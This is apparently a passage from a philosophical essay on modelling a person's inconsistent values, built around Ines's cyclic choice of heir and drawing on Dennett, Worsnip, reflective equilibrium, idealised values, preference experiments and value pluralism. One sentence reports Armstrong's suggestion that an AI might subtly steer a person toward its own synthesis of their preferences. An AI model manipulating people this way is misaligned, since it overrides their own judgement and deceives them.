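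When we use this method, we assume that the mouse draws the obvious conclusions from what it believes. If the mouse might see the cat, want to avoid it and still walk towards it, attributing those beliefs and desires doesn't help us predict what the mouse will do. We can add exceptions for some failures of reasoning, but prediction becomes more cumbersome as we add more, and eventually we would do better to study how the animal is built.

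Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this idea more exact with a picture of 900 black or white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If it shows five black bars with nine dots wrong, we can instead send a short rule for the bars and a list of the errors. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so listing the nine errors takes only 90 bits. If we reverse each dot at random with a 50% chance, describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Beliefs are real in this sense if they let us predict a person's behaviour efficiently, even though we have to treat some of that behaviour as noise.

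Two interpreters may disagree about which parts are noise. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones both predict Ella's behaviour well over many years, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures. Dennett replied that his interpreters make different predictions, and that there may still be no deeper fact about which one describes Ella's real beliefs.

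The three rankings resemble rival interpretations of this kind, because each keeps two of Ines's three choices and treats a different one as noise. More evidence might favour one ranking, though Dennett thinks it need not. If it doesn't, he would let the modeller choose on practical grounds. That may be acceptable for predicting what Ines will do next, but here the modeller's choice would determine who inherits.

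### What a finite mind can check

Dennett accepted that no real believer is perfectly rational. Cherniak (1981) asks in *Minimal Rationality* how rational a creature must be to have beliefs at all, and complains that philosophers had too readily accepted highly idealised answers.

Full consistency is too much to ask because the work of checking for it grows so quickly. The most direct way to check a set of beliefs is to go through every combination of true and false for the simple claims they contain. Each new claim doubles the number of combinations, so two claims give four and three give eight.

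| Simple claims | Combinations | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | A millionth of a second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 140 | 1.4 × 10⁴² | 4 × 10²⁵ years |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives checking the last of these numbers of combinations, 1.4 tredecillion, as an example of something humans obviously can't do. Cleverer methods can skip many combinations, but nobody has found one that is fast for every set of beliefs. Comparing beliefs two at a time would be much quicker, since 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, but it would miss conflicts like Ines's, because any two of her three choices are consistent.

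Cherniak concludes that we can demand only *minimal rationality* of a believer. She must draw some of the conclusions that follow from her beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies, enough for us to predict what she will do, but she may miss the rest. Cherniak (1983) supports this standard by examining in detail how human memory is organised.

This means Ines doesn't have to check everything she believes. But her cycle involves only three options, and she could find it in a minute if someone read her answers back to her.

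### When the conflict is in plain view

In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes that a set of attitudes is *incoherent* if part of what it is to have those attitudes is to be disposed to give up at least one of them under "full transparency". Under full transparency, the person knows and consciously recognises that she has them all, without deceiving herself.

Worsnip's example is a philosopher planning his Saturday. He would rather work on an article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, and rather volunteer than watch television, because watching television seems callous by comparison. But after a tiring week, he would rather watch television than work on the article. He can have all these preferences if he considers the options two at a time. If he announced all three together, it would sound like a joke, and Worsnip expects the philosopher would feel pressure to change one. If he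 felt no such pressure, Worsnip would say they weren't overall preferences, only desires that each counted for something.

So Ines may really have a preference cycle until the solicitor points it out. If she calmly keeps all three answers afterwards, Worsnip would deny that all three express overall preferences. The student Lichtenstein interviewed about his bets is an awkward case for this view, because he said he was satisfied with bids and choices that conflicted. But the view is hard to refute with an interview, because Worsnip can reply that people sometimes misdescribe their own attitudes, and that he is explaining what preferences are, not predicting what people will say.

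Worsnip allows exceptions for weakness of will. A woman may clearly believe that she ought to give more to charity and still not intend to. He says she has some disposition to bring her intention into line with her belief, but something else can block it. He accepts that others may want to treat preference cycles in the same way.

Worsnip also requires less than Davidson, who thought that many of a person's beliefs must be true by the interpreter's standards. For Worsnip, the person's attitudes only have to fit together. If Tim wants a beer and walks to the fridge, we infer that he thinks there is beer in it. We can infer this even if there is no beer in the fridge, or if Tim should be at a child support hearing instead.

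### The author who expects a mistake

People can be aware of some inconsistencies in their beliefs and still be comfortable with them. In David Makinson's *preface paradox* (1965), for example, an author believes every claim in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake.

Suppose she makes 300 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, and the errors are independent. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she has good reason to be about 95% sure that at least one is false.

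Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that no rational author has inconsistent beliefs of this kind. Lai calls the author Anna and considers two possibilities:

- If Anna's beliefs are fragmented, the rule that a person's beliefs should all be consistent doesn't apply to her, because it assumes a unified mind. We therefore have no reason to call her beliefs inconsistent, so they are consistent.
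- If her beliefs are unified, she can recall every claim and all the evidence for it at once. She then has no good reason to believe that one of them is false, so the paradox never arises.

In the argument about a fragmented Anna, Lai confuses breaking a rule with having inconsistent beliefs. Anna's beliefs can't all be true even if nobody should blame her for them, just as a driver with diplomatic immunity can still drive too fast. Lai could say instead that each of Anna's fragments is consistent. That might be correct, but her beliefs as a whole would still be inconsistent.

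The argument about a unified Anna has a different problem. Lai points out that it would be absurd to add such a preface to a book with only two claims if the author remembered the evidence for both. But the preface is absurd there because the book is so short. If each claim is 99% likely to be true, the chance of an error in two claims is only about 2%, and a perfect memory wouldn't make an error in 300 claims any less likely. Lai also warns that we could hardly know anything if we took remote possibilities of error seriously, such as an evil demon, but mistakes in long history books are not remote possibilities.

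A modeller can describe Anna consistently by recording that she is 99% confident in each claim and 95% confident in the preface. If the model allows only "believes" and "doesn't believe", it should keep the inconsistency, because deleting the preface would make her seem less modest than she is. The case is compatible with Davidson's view as long as she never believes that all her claims are true together. It also shows that beliefs can be inconsistent without being incoherent in Worsnip's sense, since she can announce the conflict in print and feel no pressure to give up any of them.

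### Professing equality and reacting otherwise

Anna openly states both sides of her conflict, but people sometimes say one thing and react as if they believed another. Suppose Ines sincerely says that people are equally honest wherever they come from, and argues for this well. She files the hospice's accounts unread, but when the charity sends accounts from its office in Nairobi, she feels uneasy and spends an hour checking the sums.

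The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would say there may be no plain fact about whether Ines believes in equal honesty. He thinks that to believe something is to have a range of dispositions to speak, feel and act in certain ways. Ines has some of the dispositions that go with this belief and lacks others, a state he calls "in-between believing". Similarly, if a man is talkative with friends and silent with strangers, we can describe exactly how he behaves without deciding whether he is shy.

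Tamar Gendler would say that Ines does believe in equal honesty, and that her unease comes from an *alief*, an automatic reaction that a cue can set off whatever a person believes. Johnston recounts that Gendler, having forgotten her wallet, borrowed money from a friend at a conference and then looked for her wallet to put the money in. Johnston thinks Gendler may briefly have had inconsistent beliefs, which she corrected once she noticed. An alief explains Ines's unease better than it explains her hour of checking, because checking requires her to think about which figures might be false.

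Others would say that Ines believes both that people are equally honest everywhere and that people abroad are less honest. Lai cites Eric Mandelbaum, Bendaña's co-author, who attributes gaps between professed and automatic attitudes to separately stored beliefs. Lai also notes that some philosophers treat Schwitzgebel's and Gendler's distinctions as forms of fragmentation.

| Answer | What a modeller should write down |
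|---|---|
| In-between belief | Neither "believes in equal honesty" nor "doesn't"; a list of what she says, feels and does, and when |
| Belief and alief | A belief in equal honesty, and a separate automatic unease about foreign accounts |
| Both beliefs | Two conflicting beliefs, with a note of when each guides her |

A modeller could look at new situations to try to tell whether Ines believes that people abroad are less honest or only has an automatic reaction to them. If she believes it, she should use the belief in her reasoning, for instance by suspecting a foreign builder of padding his estimate. Good evidence, such as ten years of clean audits, should also tend to weaken the belief. An automatic reaction might persist despite the audits and play no part in her reasoning about builders. If the results were mixed, the modeller could record them in Schwitzgebel's list without choosing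 between the two.

The answers also matter to an assistant who reads the accounts on her behalf. If Gendler is right, the assistant has good reason to check both sets equally, since that fits what Ines believes. If Ines has both beliefs, the assistant must choose between them. If she is in between, there is no settled belief to follow. The assistant could show her how differently she treats the two sets and ask which treatment she wants to keep.

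## The view that the model should be what the person would accept on reflection

An assistant who asks Ines how she wants the two sets of accounts treated is trying to learn what she will endorse once she has seen the conflict, rather than to describe her as she is. Her answer may match neither what she now says nor what she now does. Many philosophers think a model of a person's values should have the same aim and contain the person's *idealised values*, meaning what they would value after more information, reflection and reasoning. Such a model of Ines can be consistent even if she isn't, so her preference cycle doesn't refute it.

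This view gives up some descriptive faithfulness in the hope of gaining delegated faithfulness. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives several cases where that trade looks good. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail, which she wishes she didn't have. Francene would rather holiday in New York than San Francisco, San Francisco than Los Angeles, and Los Angeles than New York, so she keeps paying to swap one ticket for another. A friend acting on their behalf could reasonably ignore Harriet's sadistic desire and stop Francene from buying tickets.

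Carlsmith supposes that Francene, if she thought about her losses, would settle on ranking New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third. But she could break the cycle in two other places, and he doesn't explain why she would choose this one. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, agree that noticing a cycle can lead someone to change a preference. They add that a person who reverses one preference may have to reverse a second to stay consistent, and may be able to choose which one.

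### Adjusting principles and judgements

The best-known procedure for this kind of reflection comes from logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that a rule of inference is justified if it yields inferences we accept, and an inference is justified if it follows from rules we accept. If a rule and an inference clash, we change whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied the method to ethics, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he called its end point *reflective equilibrium*.

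Ines could follow the procedure like this:

1. She lists her considered judgements about particular cases, leaving out any she made while upset or with something to gain.
2. She looks for general principles that would explain them.
3. Where a principle clashes with a judgement, she revises whichever she finds less convincing.
4. She repeats this until everything fits.

Norman Daniels (1979) called this *narrow* reflective equilibrium if it involves only judgements and principles. *Wide* reflective equilibrium adds background theories, such as a theory of what inheritance is for or what parents owe to grown children. These theories may give Ines reasons, independent of her initial judgements, to prefer one set of principles. She can revise any judgement or principle.

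### Three routes through one will

Suppose the solicitor guides Ines through the procedure. When a principle clashes with a single choice, she finds the principle more convincing, and she doesn't reopen what she has already settled. He may begin with any of three conflicts:

| First conflict | Choice she reverses | Her new ranking | How she later limits a rival principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Family comes first" clashes with choosing A over K | A over K | K, H, A | Governments must count every life the same, but a mother need not |
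| "Every life counts the same" clashes with choosing H over A, since only the charity saves lives | H over A | A, K, H | Family comes first with her time, not with her savings |
| "Help those in greatest need" clashes with choosing K over H | K over H | H, A, K | Family comes first only when the family is in need |

Her children inherit on the first route, the charity on the second and the hospice on the third. At the end of each route, her principles fit her choices, and she could sincerely tell the solicitor that she had thought it through.

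A defender of the method would object that she should have reopened her earlier decisions. So suppose the solicitor shows her all three finished positions. If she compares them two at a time by who inherits, her original cycle may come back. If she compares all three at once and picks one, she has settled the will, but he could have asked her to do that at the start.

A wiser Ines might still find an argument that defeated two of the positions, whichever she had reached first, so the example shows only that some procedures can end in different places.

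### Better-informed selves

Other philosophers put more weight on knowledge. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant information she can get. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it survives this process. Ines would have to picture a night on the hospice ward and a morning in one of the charity's clinics. Brandt wanted any change in her desires to come from the information alone, not from a therapist telling her what to value.

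Peter Railton (1986) added a distinction between what an informed person would want for herself and what she would advise. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, although he wouldn't need them himself. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie depends on this advice.

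In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) makes a related proposal for a powerful AI that would act on behalf of humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. He proposes that the AI act on the wishes humanity would have if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

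That last condition goes beyond correcting factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. He also wants the AI to imagine people growing up together rather than alone, and to act only where their extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough.

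Yudkowsky names three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong:

- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, such as not wanting a banana if you get one and complaining if you don't.
- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone's volition could turn out in several ways.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

In Yudkowsky's terms, Ines's cycle is "muddle" and her three possible rankings are "spread." When there is too much of either, he wants the AI to stop and ask its programmers instead of guessing. If Ines has lost the capacity to decide, her surrogate can't wait for her to resolve the cycle.

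Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal values, has proposed a way to combine one person's conflicting preferences. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that an AI would infer most of the preferences, but would need people to supply the assumptions for doing so. The AI starts with *partial preferences*, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the AI then sorts these preferences by level, with preferences about one's own preferences above ordinary ones. It combines them from the top level down, revising its method after each level, until it has a utility function.

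Ines's family, need and years-of-life rankings illustrate this. When the three rankings counted equally, her children, the charity and the hospice tied on points. Now suppose she wishes she cared more about years of life, so the AI doubles the weight of that ranking. The charity then gets five points, her children four and the hospice three. If she also wishes to be a mother who puts her children first, the AI doubles the weight of the family ranking too, and her children get six points, the charity five and the hospice four.

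So her preferences about her preferences can settle the will, but only after someone decides how to count them. Armstrong recognizes that such preferences can also conflict or reinforce themselves. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple principle, so a method that favoured simplicity might give it more and more weight. He therefore starts with a fixed method that higher-level preferences can change only in specified ways. He aims for an adequate result, and warns that an elegant one might sacrifice some of what people care about.

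### Which idealised self?

These proposals assume that an informed and thoughtful Ines would reach a definite view. David Sobel (1994) doubted that one person could take in all the information she would need. To compare the life of an Amish villager who has never considered leaving with the life of a city dweller, she would have to know what it is like to live each one. If she lived them one after the other, her memories of the city would keep her from experiencing village life as the villager does. If someone wiped her memory between lives and restored all her memories at the end, we would have no particular reason to trust her judgement after such a shock.

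Connie Rosati (1995) added that a person who had absorbed so much might have a different character. Even if this new person reached a clear verdict, the actual Ines could ask why it should matter to her.

Carlsmith illustrates this worry with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and he can't explain its appeal to the ordinary Joe, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or his values may have become alien. A more ordinary example is a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist converted by the novel would call the change insight, but would have called it brainwashing before reading the book.

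We could try to settle such cases by first choosing the right procedure for idealising someone. Carlsmith considers three ways to justify that choice:

- We could choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, but if what Ines knows now can't tell her how to rank two things she values for their own sake, knowing more facts may not help. It also doesn't fix how far simple principles should override intuitions.
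- We could use the procedure she now favours. She may be as torn about that as she is about her will, and she would have no way to discover that she had favoured a bad procedure. Some people would choose one that locked in their present errors.
- We could use the procedure she would favour after being idealised. This is circular, and almost any procedure would pass, because a brainwashed person may well approve of brainwashing.

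Carlsmith also asks why preferences about preferences should have special authority. Harriet's wish not to be sadistic is a desire, and so is her sadism. Most of us would side with the wish, but we may do so because we think sadism is bad, not because the wish is about another desire.

Defenders reply that Railton's informed self only gives advice, so Ines doesn't have to share its tastes. Rosati (1996) suggested that a person's reactions under idealised conditions count only if she, as she is now, would care about what she would want under those conditions. This deals with estrangement, but it relies on her present attitudes and so has the same problems as Carlsmith's second option. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ.

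Yudkowsky thinks the values of our distant selves can more easily justify forbidding something than requiring it. If our unimaginably distant selves will probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he thinks that may justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. He also thinks a human helper shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. Armstrong is less strict about consent. He has suggested that the AI might subtly steer a person towards its synthesis if the synthesis were safe enough, because people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they truly want.

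Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge. Even if they don't, they may still agree on a good deal. All three of Ines's rankings, for example, rule out leaving the money to the crooked solicitor, though they don't settle which of the three recipients should inherit. Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves have authority only if we choose to give it to them, so at some point we have to decide what to value. Ines can do that while she is well, but if a surrogate decides for her, the result isn't her own reflection.

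### What people do when they see a conflict

Savage's change of mind about Allais's gambles is the classic case of someone revising a choice on reflection. Broome had criticised arguments that assume people can reason their way to rationality. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) conclude that this criticism does not apply to Savage's own reasoning. Finding out how many other people would reason as he did would take empirical research.

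Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. After answering, each person read an argument for the opposite pattern of answers and then chose again. Those who had broken Savage's axiom read his case for ignoring any outcome that is the same whichever gamble you choose, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments with real payments that support the finding.

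In one of these, with 147 participants, 60 people broke the axiom at first, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. The share who broke the axiom was about 41% both before and after the reading. Both arguments changed minds, so what a person accepted on reflection partly depended on which argument she had read.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first offered 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules for choosing between lotteries. Anyone who accepted a rule agreed that it could determine a choice for them, with real money at stake. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who prefers a first lottery to a second and the second to a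 third should choose the third over the first, which is Ines's pattern. This rule was accepted by 11% of participants, while 83% accepted transitivity.

The participants then chose between lotteries, and 43% of those who had accepted transitivity broke it at least once. The researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule or keep both.

| Rules accepted and then broken | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule only | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
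|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| The six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. This is good evidence for idealised values in the case of transitivity. But they didn't design the experiment to find out what kind of choices people moved towards, so we can't use it to predict which of her three choices Ines would give up, and therefore who would inherit.

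Later work has narrowed their conclusion. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for the fact that each person contributed several answers. They found that people revised their choices to fit a rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity, and the other says that if you choose K when K, H and A are all available, you should also choose K when only K and H are. Bayle and colleagues also tested the second rule in a new experiment with 451 people, which confirmed the original results, though the effects were smaller.

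Herweg and colleagues found much more defiance. They left out the opposite rules, which they suspected had made the real ones look good by comparison. They also had their 237 participants review all their choices about a rule together, and used lotteries that gave people a reason to break it. In one pair, the first lottery was slightly better by the usual standard. Both gave a 20% chance of the top prize of €30, and the chance of getting nothing was 38% with the first and 42% with the second. But someone who chose the first had a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret may knowingly choose the worse lottery.

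In 240 cases, a participant broke a rule and then responded in a way that was easy to interpret. In about 70% of them, the participant rejected the rule and went on breaking it, and in the rest, the participant accepted the rule and corrected the choices. Deliberate violations also outnumbered mistakes when the rule was transitivity. Both this experiment and the earlier one asked people to reflect on their own conflicts, but the majority accepted the rules in the earlier experiment and rejected them in this one. The lotteries, the display and the way people reviewed their choices all differed between the two, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

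### Experts and discomfort

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested whether people with more practice at reflection are harder to sway. They asked more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to judge pairs of moral dilemmas, such as whether to save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, and whether to save them by pushing one person into its path. The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as it affected other people's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Ines's three routes rely on this kind of effect, since what she considers first influences the principle she ends up with.

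In a second study (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effects, even among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. However, a short pause involves much less reflection than Rawls's method, and the philosophers weren't shown how the order had influenced them.

People may also revise their views just to feel better. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that inconsistency causes an unpleasant state, *cognitive dissonance*, which people try to reduce. If he was right, Ines might settle on a ranking because it ended her discomfort rather than because she had found better reasons for it.

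Recent research has weakened two of the best-known pieces of evidence for the theory. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated a classic experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. The researchers asked some participants to write an essay against their own opinion, stressing that they were free to refuse, and told others to write one without giving them that choice. The theory predicts that the first group will change their opinion more, since they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote, but the two groups didn't differ significantly. People who wrote against their opinion ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay, but this could have happened because they had thought of new arguments.

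The other support was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger and two colleagues described a group whose leader had predicted a great flood. They reported that when no flood came, the believers became more committed and started seeking converts. Thomas Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to argue that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date and fell apart soon after it, and that the researchers had interfered with events. These problems don't undermine the finding by Enisman and colleagues that choosing changes preferences, which came from a different kind of experiment, but they make it less clear that discomfort explains such changes.

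### How to test whether reflection converges

None of these experiments followed people from different starting points to a settled view. Researchers could do so by recruiting people whose choices between charities repeatedly form a cycle. They would randomly assign each person a first conflict to resolve. Over several weeks, everyone would consider the same facts, principles and arguments in different orders, and could reopen any earlier decision. Their final rankings would determine where real donations went.

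If reflection converges, the starting point should stop predicting the final ranking. Suppose 50% of people who began from one starting point put a certain charity first, compared with 30% of those who began from another. With about 90 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. They would need a larger sample to show that the starting point makes almost no difference. If 40% of both groups chose that charity, it would take about 400 people in each to have the same chance of ruling out a gap of ten points or more.

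Equal percentages wouldn't be enough, because two groups of people who answered at random would also match. The researchers would have to bring everyone back months later and take them through a different route. They could also show each person the finished reasoning of someone who had started elsewhere, and see whether it changed the reader's mind. People who returned to the same ranking by every route, and kept it after reading the rival reasoning, would have idealised values that a model could describe. If people like Ines kept whichever ranking they had reached first, a surrogate who asked what Ines would accept on reflection would have to decide where her reflection should begin.

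## The view that conflicting values can be worth keeping

Some philosophers think a person can reflect well and still be divided at the end, whereas those who ask where Ines's reflection should begin expect it to end in a single ranking. These philosophers, called *value pluralists*, hold that there are several basic goods that don't all reduce to one. If they are right, Ines may feel pulled towards her children, the hospice and the charity because each has a real claim on her. A model that kept only one of those claims would be simpler but would leave out part of what she values.

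### What a right choice leaves behind

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic argument for this view in a 1965 article, "Ethical Consistency". He compared conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose Ines believes that the hospice was founded in 1980 and also that it was founded in 1985. If she looks it up and finds that it was 1985, she drops the other belief and doesn't miss it. But if she wants to see her grandchildren on Saturday and also wants to visit her sister, and can't do both, she may still regret missing the one she gives up. Williams thought duties resemble desires in this respect. His best-known example was Agamemnon, who in Greek myth must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon the war he is leading. Even if he acts for the best, he has reason to regret what he did, so the duty he failed to meet can't have been a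 simple mistake.

This causes trouble for the usual logic of "ought":

1. Ines ought to provide for her children.
2. She ought to repay the hospice for nursing her husband.
3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
4. If she ought to do both, she can do both.
5. She can't do both, because she doesn't have enough money.

Williams rejected the third step, which logicians call *agglomeration*. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) defends Williams's account of moral conflict but considers it too crude to reject the rule in every case. For example, a woman who ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door clearly ought to do both. Beirlaen would therefore modify the rule.

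The argument also relies heavily on regret. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. Ines could be sorry that the hospice has to close a ward without thinking that she had wronged it. Her regret would then show that the hospice still matters to her, but not that she had a duty to it. A philosopher who wants to prove that moral dilemmas exist has to establish that duty, but someone who is only modelling Ines's values doesn't, because the model should contain what still matters to her.

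The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a moral dilemma doesn't mean there is anything wrong with a person's principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* (2024), most philosophers had called a moral code inconsistent if its demands could ever conflict. Marcus called a code consistent if a person could meet all its demands in some possible circumstances. "Keep your promises" and "prevent harm" pass this test, even though someone who has promised to return weapons to a man now planning an attack can't obey both. A single principle can also produce a dilemma when someone owes the same thing to two people and can give it to only one.

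Ines's duties also pass the test, because she could meet them all if she had more savings. But no amount of money would make her preference cycle fit a single ranking, so Marcus's argument is a better defense of the values behind her three choices than of the choices themselves.

Marcus thought people should feel guilty even about a duty they couldn't avoid breaking, because guilt moves them to arrange their lives so that they face fewer dilemmas. The philosopher Philippa Foot criticised this view, and Marcus later conceded that avoiding dilemmas can get in the way of a rich and fulfilling life.

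### Taking both sides

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, thought that ambivalence was bad for people. As Feldman and Hazlett explain in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, he considered a person *ambivalent* only if she sides with both of two conflicting desires. A reluctant smoker who craves a cigarette but sides entirely with her wish to stop counts as *wholehearted*. Frankfurt called ambivalence "a disease of the will" and wanted people to become finally clear about which side they were on, though he admitted that it is sometimes reasonable to be drawn in several directions.

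Feldman and Hazlett reply with the case of Sergio, who has fun with his boyfriend David but minds that David is bored by ideas, and so is torn between staying and leaving. If becoming wholehearted meant leaving, and leaving meant unbearable loneliness, Sergio would be better off ambivalent. They think such cases are common. Frankfurt could answer that Sergio would be even better off loving David without reservation. But Sergio would then have to stop caring whether his partner shares his more serious side, and he may be right to care.

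Patricia Marino, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, defends conflicting values on different grounds. She thinks that people can reason well about morality without arranging their values into a system. A review of her book *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes an example much like Ines's: one principle requires equal resources for all children, and another requires more for our own. Frankfurt would want Ines to choose one principle, but Marino would let her keep both and decide which matters more in each kind of case, as long as she treats similar cases alike. Marino calls this requirement *case consistency*.

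The reviewer finds it hard to see how anyone could prioritise two principles that directly oppose each other. Ines can put her own children first in her will and count all children equally when she votes. But if both principles apply to the same savings, following one means disregarding the other that time, though she remains ready to follow it the next time.

### A small sum that settles nothing

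Frankfurt held that an ambivalent person neither prefers one option nor likes them equally. Economists say that such a person has *incomplete preferences*, because he leaves a pair of options unranked. An argument about small sums of money shows that this differs from indifference, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose Ines can't rank the hospice against the charity, and a donor offers to add $100 to the charity's bequest. She prefers the charity with the extra $100 to the charity without it, so if she had liked the hospice and the charity equally, she would now prefer the charity. If she still can't choose, she didn't like them equally. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. Joseph Raz made it with a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments about preferences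 back to the 1950s.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Some think that one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but we don't know which. Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Derek Parfit thought that two such options could be roughly equal, and Ruth Chang thinks they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different arts that "equally creative" seems wrong. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, so it must be possible to compare creativity across the two arts.

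Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, were the first to test ordinary people's judgements about such choices. They found that a significant majority showed the small-improvement pattern. They also tested whether people found the options incomparable. If two careers can't be compared, a person who picks law once it comes with extra holidays must be choosing it for the holidays, so people who care more about holidays should need fewer of them. They concluded that in some hard cases people do not treat the options as incomparable, and that rough equality or parity fits the results better.

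### A set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, so modellers can use a set of functions instead. One option ranks above another only if every function in the set assigns it a higher number. If the order differs between functions, the pair stays unranked.

One set for Ines contains two functions. The first gives more weight to people close to her, and the second to the number of lives saved. In both, one point is worth as much as adding $1,000 to a bequest.

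| Recipient | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Children (K) | 20 | 12 |
| Hospice (H) | 15 | 10 |
| Charity (A) | 10 | 18 |

Both functions rank K above H, so Ines prefers her children to the hospice. They rank H and A in opposite orders, and K and A too, so she has no preference in either pair. An extra $100 raises the charity's numbers to 10.1 and 18.1 but leaves it unranked against the hospice, as in the small-improvement argument. Adding more than $5,000 to the charity's bequest would put the charity ahead on both functions, and adding more than $8,000 to the hospice's bequest instead would put the hospice ahead on both. The width of the range between those two changes measures how far she is from being able to compare the charity and the hospice.

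Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells in 1998, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004, showed that a set of utility functions can represent anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except completeness. Their results assume a finite number of outcomes and a slightly stronger continuity axiom. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

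No such set can represent all three choices in Ines's cycle as strict preferences, because every function in it would have to contain the whole cycle, and no utility function can. The set can't represent even two of them this way. If every function ranks K above H and H above A, then every function ranks K above A, which contradicts her third choice. So the set can represent only one of her choices as a preference and must treat the other two as picks between unranked options.

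That may be what happened. With the functions in the table, Ines chose K over H because she preferred it, and picked H over A and A over K only because she had to say something. But a different set of functions could make either of the other choices the real preference, and we can't tell from her three answers which set is correct. The explanation becomes less plausible if she gives the same three answers every time without hesitating. The cyclic preferences that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reported would not fit any set of utility functions.

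### Wanting a thing and its opposite

The set represents a conflict as a missing preference, whereas Ines may feel that she has two, wanting the charity to inherit and also wanting it not to. This isn't yet a contradiction because, as Feldman and Hazlett point out, a person can easily desire something and also desire its opposite, even though nobody can both desire it and not desire it.

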